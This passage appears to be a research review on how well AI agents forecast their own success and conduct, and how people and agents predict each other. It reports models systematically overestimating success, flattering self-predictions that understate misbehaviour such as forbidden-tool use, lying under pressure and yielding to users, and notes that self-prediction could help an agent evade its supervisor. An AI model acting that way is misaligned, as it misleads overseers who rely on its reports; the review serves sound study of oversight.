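Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 software problems to agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read files but not run code. Sometimes it saw only the problem and the existing code, sometimes part of the first agent's work, and sometimes the finished solution. In another condition, it had to look for bugs in the solution before estimating.

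| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average estimate** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

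Every average is far too high. Always predicting the model's actual success rate, whatever the problem, would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models. The agents' best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Estimates made before the work were slightly better at telling successes from failures than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewers had more information. The differences aren't statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for discrimination is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. But the pattern was the same for all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the setting's exact name. The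 agent's solution was tidy but failed, and the reviewer who saw it put the chance of success at 82%.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. Confidence fell by roughly the same amount on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. A drop in the agent's confidence at 5 pm is therefore, on its own, a poor reason for the supervisor to step in.

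### What does looking for bugs change?

An ordinary reviewer reads the solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. A bug-finding reviewer is instead prompted to look for problems, such as unusual cases in which the code would break, and to report them before giving a probability. In one task, an incorrect solution made a small, sensible-looking addition to a library catalogue's code. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later piece of code would leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

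Across the whole experiment, this prompt gave the best-calibrated estimates for all three models. But when agents are overconfident, lowering every estimate by the same amount would also improve calibration, even if the agents found no bugs. That seems to be what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex. Its estimates fell by 11 percentage points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. The evaluator could have subtracted 12 points from each ordinary estimate instead of paying for the search, which more than doubled the price of a review. Gemini's estimates fell more on failures (18 points) than on successes (5), as did Claude's (16 and 8). We would expect this if the two models were finding real bugs, but neither difference was significant.

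The supervisor can correct for overconfidence herself if she has records. Suppose the agent gave about a 0.85 chance of success before each of 40 similar migrations, and 24 finished cleanly. She should then treat its next forecast of 0.85 as roughly 0.60, which is also her own forecast. The correction would improve the agent's calibration but not its discrimination, so she still wouldn't know which migrations to watch.

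She might also ask agents running on other models for a second opinion, but three agents all expecting a clean migration would be weak evidence that it will be clean. In the experiment, the three models' estimates before the work fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Since their average estimates were so high, they must mostly have agreed that the task would succeed. The bug-finding reviews agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those agreements were correct, which is about 17 correct agreements per 100 tasks, compared with 11 for the estimates made before the work.

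### Tasks closer to a migration

Those agents were repairing software, whereas a migration mostly involves running commands on a server. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on 189 tasks of that kind, including configuring systems and processing data. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The two small models were more overconfident, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

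GLM-5.2 also had less room to be overconfident. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at the easier tasks, so it couldn't have overestimated its success there by more than 27 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their estimates may have depended mostly on how easy the task looked, and little on which model was doing it. Their estimates did differ on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

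### Reasonable decisions based on bad estimates

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would succeed at from those they would fail. An overconfident agent could still make good decisions if it allowed for its overconfidence, and the second experiment tested this.

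In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of coding work in a row. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could still see its earlier attempts and their results. Half of the tasks were beyond its ability, so a model that accepted every offer would make no profit on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would average 50 cents per offer.

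After repeated failures, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also remained overconfident and got no better at predicting which jobs it could do, but it became more cautious. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose.

The decisions themselves were close to rational if we take the estimates at face value. Each model had a threshold and accepted nearly every job above it and declined nearly every job below it. The threshold also shows how much the model dislikes losing money. Suppose a model starts accepting at 0.80, so that it doesn't mind either way at exactly that point. If its present balance has a value of 0 and gaining a dollar has a value of 1, the value v of losing a dollar must satisfy:

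0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × v = 0

This gives v = −4, so the model weighs a loss four times as heavily as an equal gain. Barkan and colleagues calculated this value for every model and found that all of them were risk-averse. The models gave their estimate and then their decision in the same reply, which may have made them look more consistent.

In the migration, a sensible rule could therefore produce a bad decision. Suppose the supervisor tells the agent to go ahead if it is at least 80% sure of a clean finish, and to ask her otherwise. The agent says it is 85% sure and goes ahead. If its record shows that it finishes cleanly only 60% of the time when it says 85%, it followed the rule but should have asked. She would do better to apply the threshold to the corrected figure of 60%.

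In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after their first action.

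This seems to conflict with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that confidence fell during the work. The difference may be because a second agent judged an unfinished record in their study, whereas here the working agent judged its own progress. The studies also used different models. In both, more information often did not improve discrimination. Neither study tested people on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models discriminated about as well as people or better, so people may not be much better at predicting their own success.

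Barkan and colleagues point out that better self-prediction would also help an agent that tried to evade its supervisor, because it could better judge which attempts were likely to fail.

### Can training improve an agent's forecasts?

Developers can reward an agent for forecasting its own success accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, the agent received a reward for each forecast based on its Brier score.

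Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts at simulated household chores, text games and online shopping. Its AUROC improved in all three, but there was a simpler possible explanation. Failed attempts tend to go on for longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. An agent that became less confident with every step would get a good AUROC without knowing anything about how the task was going. Hathidara therefore tested how well the step number and the length of the agent's output could predict success by themselves:

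| AUROC | Household chores | Text games | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Confidence after training, with those two factors removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The simple predictor beat the trained agent in two of the three settings. The last row shows that the agent had still learned something else, especially about shopping.

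Hathidara then trained the agent while it did new household chores. The trained agents were much better calibrated, but largely because they had learned that they usually failed. Their average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. To rule out the effect of run length, Hathidara looked at only the first three steps. The AUROC for those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward. Task success stayed at about 20%, so the agents hadn't improved their forecasts by failing on purpose.

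Most of this gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. Training didn't make the agent significantly better at telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed attempts at the same task, which was the comparison Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. In the text games, there was some improvement early in the attempt. An agent trained this way might be good at warning the supervisor at 3 pm that this is a difficult database, but not at noticing at 4:30 that this attempt has gone wrong. As with distances between forecasts, she should compare its estimates only with those from the same stage of other migrations.

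### Does an agent know how it tends to behave?

The supervisor's second question was whether the agent would take the database offline. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied questions about conduct using nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to users. It tested nine models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, making twelve entries.

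In one evaluation, a model answers questions in various school and university subjects, and a user then insists that its correct answers are wrong. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in for each subject and asked it to predict those rates. They then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates. A model gets a high correlation if it knows in which subjects it gives in most often, even if its predictions are all too low. Averaged over models and evaluations, the results were:

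| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **Description of the situation** | |
| The model's answer about itself | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| **The model's record in other situations** | |
| The model's answer about itself | 0.19 |
| A different model's answer about it | 0.28 |
| **The exact test items** | |
| The model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
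| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| **No questions asked** | |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

With only a description, the models' answers about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models did about as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants, but very little knowledge of themselves in particular.

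This result is unsurprising on the evaluation that measures how well models answer questions in each subject, because models behave nearly alike there and there is little specific to each one to know. But they differ a lot on the evaluation closest to the supervisor's question, in which they play an airline's customer service agent and a customer keeps demanding a change that the airline's policy forbids. The correlation there was 0.01 with a description and 0.11 with the test items. Other models' behaviour didn't help either, at −0.09. These figures are imprecise because each model had only seven test situations. The items also showed only the start of a long conversation, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

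The models' answers were somewhat specific to each model. When a model was given the test items, its answers about itself still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after allowing for how other models behaved. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items carefully, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

### A flattering bias

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted more favorable results. When a high rate would be harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so they weren't just choosing lower numbers. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it deserves a little more caution.

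In some cases the models predicted that they would not misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer on any subject. In an evaluation that pressured agents to use a forbidden tool, the models' predictions of how often they would use it were 42 points too low on average.

The supervisor should therefore be wary if the agent promises not to take the database offline. She would probably get a less biased answer by describing the exact situation and asking how often a capable AI agent would take it offline. But that answer is about capable agents in general, so it won't help her choose between two agents or notice that hers is unusually reckless.

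### What did fine-tuning change?

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, training them further on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but didn't consistently improve at predicting other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions could partly describe their behaviour before fine-tuning.

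The researchers then tried an easier kind of self-prediction, in which a model sees one prompt and predicts a property of its own reply, such as the second word. After training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its descriptions of its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis, still to be tested, that would explain why they found so little self-knowledge when other researchers have found some. When a model reads a prompt, its internal calculations may already contain information about its reply, and training can teach the model to report that information. But how often the model breaks rules across hundreds of situations isn't contained in any one of those calculations.

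### The evidence for some self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested the easier task. They trained models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, then asked them to predict how they would respond to new prompts, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. After the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49%.

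A model might learn to predict its own behaviour from patterns in its training examples, as any outsider could. To check for this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions changed to match. They take these results as evidence of introspection, meaning that the model has information about itself that isn't available from its training data. Their method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

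*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage might come from differences between the two models. Llama may be better suited than GPT-4o to learning Llama's patterns, even without introspection. To avoid this problem, the study compared many models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

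Comparisons with an outsider are important because a model can report correctly on itself through ordinary inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a sentence and then correctly reports its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Another model could report the temperature just as accurately after reading the same sentence. The first model also tended to report a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting.

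Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection by changing a model's internal state directly. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced inside a Claude model. He then explained to the model that he might inject thoughts into its neural network and, while adding that pattern to its internal activity, asked whether it detected one. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The explanation helped a lot. When he injected concepts but asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

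It's hard to see how the model could do this without some access to its internal state. But it failed about 80% of the time, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up the details it added, such as how the thought felt.

In another of his experiments, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended. The model's answers about its intentions therefore seem to draw on its earlier internal state. If the supervisor asks an agent whether it meant to take the database offline, its answer could have some basis, but an agent can evidently be misled about this too.

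Both experiments were about a model's present or past state. A test in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) is closer to predicting conduct. Models read ethical dilemmas with two options and predicted, without reasoning, which one they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were, so it could partly predict how reasoning would change its choices. Across the benchmark's four tasks, which also included predicting a particular word in their replies, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them.

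This is perhaps the most encouraging result for the supervisor, who wants to know at 2:45 what the agent will decide at 5:40. But Naphade and colleagues didn't ask the models what AI systems in general would choose after reasoning. If GPT-5.2 had answered that question equally well, its success would show general knowledge of how reasoning affects AI systems, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A dilemma settled in one reply is also much simpler than a three-hour job with a changing network.

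### Running a copy instead of asking

An evaluator who can run a copy of the agent in the situation doesn't need the agent to predict what it would do. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two methods in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. They then asked the models to answer as they would have if they hadn't known those facts.

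The models were very bad at this. With the instruction, GPT-4.1's answers were 2.4 times as far from its blind answers as without it, and Qwen's were four times as far. A fresh copy that never sees the facts gives the blind answer by definition. When Christian and Mazor let them consult such a copy, the models mostly accepted its decision. But GPT-4.1 accepted it in only 35% of the cases where it had to imagine not knowing, so it is safer for the evaluator to run the copy.

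If the supervisor mentions her doubts about the migration, she may influence the agent's forecast. To check, the evaluator should load the agent's record from before she spoke into a copy of the agent and ask the copy for its forecast. Asking the original agent what it would have said otherwise is unlikely to help.

The same approach works for conduct, but only if the rehearsal is realistic. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI system write new scenarios similar to those in their evaluations, and measured what each model did in them. This behaviour had a correlation of only 0.14 with the model's behaviour in the real evaluations, compared with 0.24 for asking the model about the exact items. The evaluator should therefore rehearse this migration rather than a loosely similar job.

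### Are newer models better?

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest leading models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests of conduct were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The newest in Kaddour and colleagues' tests of overconfidence were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the newest in Lindsey's experiments was Claude Opus 4.1.

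Trends among older models don't give a clear prediction for newer ones. In Barkan and colleagues' short programming tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The two most capable models Lindsey tested were the best at detecting injected thoughts, though capability made little difference among the rest. Blandfort and Pawar found no significant improvement in self-reports between small and leading models, but their margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest one.

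The supervisor should therefore recheck her correction whenever the model behind her agent changes. If the new model's estimate of 0.85 is accurate, lowering it to 0.60 would lead her to keep a colleague late unnecessarily.

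## How well do people and agents predict each other?

The supervisor can predict what the agent will do herself instead of relying on the agent's own forecast. To test her predictions, an evaluator shows her a situation, asks what the agent will do and then lets the agent act. For example, the evaluator could pause a rehearsal of the migration at 5:40, when the copying is running late, and ask, "In the next five minutes, will the agent take the database offline, message you or carry on copying?"

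As with the label predictions in ALMANAC, her score means little unless it beats always giving the commonest answer.

### Forecasting the next few moves

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, using a simple computer game in which a character moves around a grid and carries coloured blocks. In some games, the character followed one of ten short programs, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In others, people acted out the same routines. Forecasters saw the first 20 steps of a game and predicted the next five actions. Twenty-five people forecast the human players, and another study used the same set-up for the programs.

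Jha and colleagues compared these people with their own method, ROTE. A language model writes many small programs that could explain the steps so far, and ROTE gives more weight to the ones that fit better:

P(program | steps) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | situation, program)

ROTE assumes that, with probability 1 − ε, the character takes the action a program predicts, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, each unpredicted action has a probability of 0.02. A program that fits all 20 steps then gets (0.9/0.02)², or about 2,000, times as much weight as one that was equally plausible beforehand but fits only 18.

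ROTE was about as accurate as people at predicting both human players and programs, although a study with 25 forecasters could have missed a modest difference. ROTE predicted some repetitive routines better than people did, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better at anticipating the clockwise patrol and the pink blocks.

The supervisor has a harder job, because her agent isn't following a ten-line script and she needs to look hours ahead. Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents built on language models doing simulated household chores. It predicted which tool the agents would use next better than the other automated methods did, but no people made forecasts in that test.

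Watching an agent for longer may not help predict it if the situation then changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. An observer can rule out a decision in a new situation only if some alternative looks better to the agent under every internal model that fits its past behaviour. The agent is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

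Suppose the supervisor has watched ten migrations that all ran on time. An agent that puts uptime first would have behaved the same way in all ten as one that puts the deadline first. She can probably rule out that the agent will delete the customer table at 5:40, but she can't tell from her records whether it will take the database offline. One rehearsal with a slow network would be more useful than ten more migrations that run on time.

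### Do people expect agents to choose as they would?

When people lack that kind of evidence, they seem to rely on their own preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in the same nine problems and a tenth. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average answer.

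In every problem, participants' average prediction of what the chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. Participants also tended to predict choices like their own. For example, those who bet a lot tended to expect the chatbot to bet a lot. Participants with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

He and colleagues describe the two errors with one equation. Let a be the person's own choice, ā the average human choice and b the difference between the AI's actual choice and ā. The person expects the AI to choose:

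ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb

Someone with correct beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means that the person projects more of their own taste onto the AI, and a lower r means that they underestimate how far the AI differs from people in general. For example, if the supervisor would accept 2 minutes of downtime to save the deadline, the average supervisor 10, and the agent 30, then with ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.25 she expects the agent to accept 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 minutes. She correctly expects it to tolerate more downtime than she would, but her estimate is only about a third of the true figure.

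In a later experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They projected their own tastes onto the participants about as strongly as people had projected theirs onto the AI, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. This makes sense because people's tastes are mostly similar, so their own tastes are a decent guide to other people's.

These errors also mean that a better AI can leave its users worse off. Suppose the loss from delegating is b², the loss from using a safe default is 1, and investigating the problem properly isn't worthwhile. A user with r = 0.5 expects an AI with b = 2.1 to cause a loss of 1.10, so she uses the default. If developers reduce b to 1.9, she expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates, but the true loss is 3.61. This result is theoretical, and He and colleagues didn't observe anyone delegating. They also expect the gap between AI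 choices and average human choices to vary with newer models, whereas people with different tastes will probably keep making different predictions about the same AI.

### What do people expect AI to be good at?

In a 2023 experiment, participants answered questions alongside another person or an AI agent and repeatedly assessed their teammate's performance. They expected the AI agents to do significantly better than people on average, and to vary less between types of problem. The second expectation is more dangerous for a supervisor, who may see an agent copy records well and assume it will also handle a locked table well.

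In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate, and they were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

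The revisions were sensible by human standards but often wrong about the models. In one case, Llama 2 70B kept track of football players as they swapped positions, which made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed to solve it.

Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs, as generated by a small program trained on the survey, would match the performance of eight models. GPT-4 matched best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for a cautious user who required 99%. The scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however. A stronger model answers more questions correctly, but people who see it succeed can also come to trust it with questions it will get wrong.

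Those models are now very old. A newer paper, *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), argues that people's intuitions about how AI generalises are still very inaccurate. In its example, Claude Code kept failing to set up a valid chess endgame, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. A person who could write such code would presumably have thought to do this. One example doesn't measure how often people's intuitions fail, so repeating Vafa and colleagues' survey with current agents would be more informative.

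People may be better at judging an AI system after watching it work. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) describes experiments in which untrained users assessed an AI system's accuracy on a map-based task fairly well, but tended to sort its performance into a few categories, such as good or bad. A supervisor who did this might treat an agent that succeeds 85% of the time as if it always succeeded.

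Professionals who use agents a lot have a lower opinion of the agents' judgement. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 early adopters to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. Participants gave colleagues a goal and room to explore (the "compass"), but gave the AI detailed steps and compulsory check-ins (the "railway tracks"). One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's version plus an order to report at least once a day, assuming that it would otherwise "just steamroll right ahead".

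This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 experiment, because someone can expect an agent to know more than a colleague and still doubt that it will notice when a plan no longer makes sense. Petridis and colleagues never ran the instructions, so they didn't test whether these 16 people's expectations of AI were right.

### Does an explanation make an agent easier to predict?

The supervisor could ask the agent to explain an earlier decision and use the explanation to predict the next one. Researchers call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it helps an observer work out what the system would do with a different input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. An observer would infer that the model will also say starfish swim. If it says they don't, the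 explanation has misled the observer, even though both of the model's answers are correct.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which introduced the idea, calls an explanation precise if the observer's inferences from it match what the model does, and general if it supports inferences about many different inputs. "I copied this table first because its name starts with A" might be precise, but the supervisor could infer very little from it about 5:40.

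*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a fair two-phase test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. The observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, then predicts the model's answer to the new question. In the second phase, the observer also sees the explanation and predicts again. The first phase keeps the explanation from getting credit for predictions the observer could have made without it.

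Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran both phases with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered questions:

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
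| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by a language model (three sets) | 46–58% | 47–58% |
| **All questions** | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but a gain of two percentage points over about 700 questions could be chance. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a supervisor may watch less closely without being any better at predicting what she'll miss. Even with the explanation, people did worse than chance when a question reversed an assumption, and those cases are the most like a migration that stops going to plan.

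The participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail in the explanation led participants to abandon a correct guess. For example, after GPT-4 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

Language models gained more from the explanations than people did, with increases of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so models are poor stand-ins for human observers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models didn't help any of five observer models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weak observers but hurt the strong ones, because the trained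 explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

The supervisor can run a small version of this test herself. If the agent says it copied one table at a time because the old disk is slow, she can predict that it will copy several at once from a fast disk, and then test that prediction in a rehearsal.

### Can agents predict people?

The agent also has to predict the supervisor, for instance whether she will accept its work or want changes. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals working on their own projects with AI agents, mostly Claude. The professionals came from 40 occupations, including architecture, law and music production. In the 692 cases where the researchers could see what happened to an agent's output, people adopted it unchanged 66% of the time, modified it 19% and rejected it 15%.

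Several leading models then watched video of the work up to the moment the agent delivered its output, and forecast which of the three would happen. In a separate test, the video also included the person's response, so the models only had to recognise it. The scores are F1 averages, which give the three responses equal weight:

| | Forecasting the response | Recognising the response |
|---|---|---|
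| Always answering "adopt" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.71 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores come from about half of the cases. All three models beat the simple baseline, but their predictions were too optimistic or too insensitive to rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted "adopt" for 71% of the outputs that people went on to reject. Giving the models more of the earlier work made little consistent difference.

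The models also guessed how satisfied each person was with the collaboration, from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average guess was 4.83 for people who gave a 1 and 4.95 for people who gave a 5. Because most people were satisfied, always guessing 5 produced smaller errors than any model did.

The recognition scores suggest that some of the difficulty is in following the video, since even the best model often misread a response it could see. Hayati and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same forecasts, so we don't know how much better a human colleague would have done. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of health behaviour, found that language models predicted what people in described scenarios would do about as well as human raters did, though both sets of predictions differed from how real people behaved.

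An agent that could predict what would surprise its supervisor could explain itself at the right times. In the master's thesis *Expect the unexpected*, Kerstholt (2023) tried to predict which events in a cooperative card game would surprise a player. A model trained on games between programs performed at chance. Training on human games raised its F1 score from 0.53 to 0.65, but the results varied a lot between players.

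### When people don't do what they say

If a supervisor tells the agent at 3 pm that she'll be at her desk at 5:40 to approve any shutdown, the agent has to decide how much to rely on that. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, but defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Forty-two students played six rounds against each of five versions of GPT-4o with different personalities, and could chat before every decision. Almost all of the students' announcements were promises to cooperate, and they broke 28% of those promises.

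Eight fairly small open models predicted each decision from the earlier decisions in that game, with and without the conversation just before it:

| Rounds in which the student announced a decision | Correct from earlier decisions | Correct with the conversation added |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept to it (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke it (176) | 65% | 17% |
| **All (646)** | 73% | 74% |

The overall figures don't show the effect of the conversation, which led the models to predict that nearly every student would keep their word. In 53 rounds, students said they would make a choice they hadn't made earlier in that game. The models gave them a 13% chance of keeping their word based on past decisions alone, and a 69% chance when the conversation was included. The students kept their word 40% of the time.

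The models' predictions also barely changed with which agent the students were playing. Students cooperated with the agreeable agent in 71% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 55%, but the models predicted 64% and 63% on average. Similarly, a supervisor may approve one agent's requests much more readily than another's, and a forecast based on her general habits would miss this.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the excess trust by giving the models a list of what each student had said and then done in each earlier round. In the 53 difficult rounds, the predicted chance that a student would keep a promise fell from 69% to 40%, which was the true rate. The agent could keep a similar record of whether its supervisor was available when she said she would be. She has less reason to bluff than a player in this game, but a meeting that overruns could still make her late.

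### How far can people's own reports be trusted?

People can also be wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In other experiments, people's accounts of what had influenced them were generally no more accurate than the guesses of outsiders.

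Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory instead of observing their own thinking. The language models Blandfort and Pawar studied seem to have done something similar, since they described AI systems in general better than themselves.

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller replied that some of these tests were unfair. Researchers often measured an influence by comparing groups, but each participant had experienced only one version of the situation and couldn't know how the other group had behaved. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask when people can report their mental processes than whether they can. Ericsson and Simon gave one answer in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). People can usually report what they are attending to during a task, but they may have to infer why they did something if asked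 afterwards.

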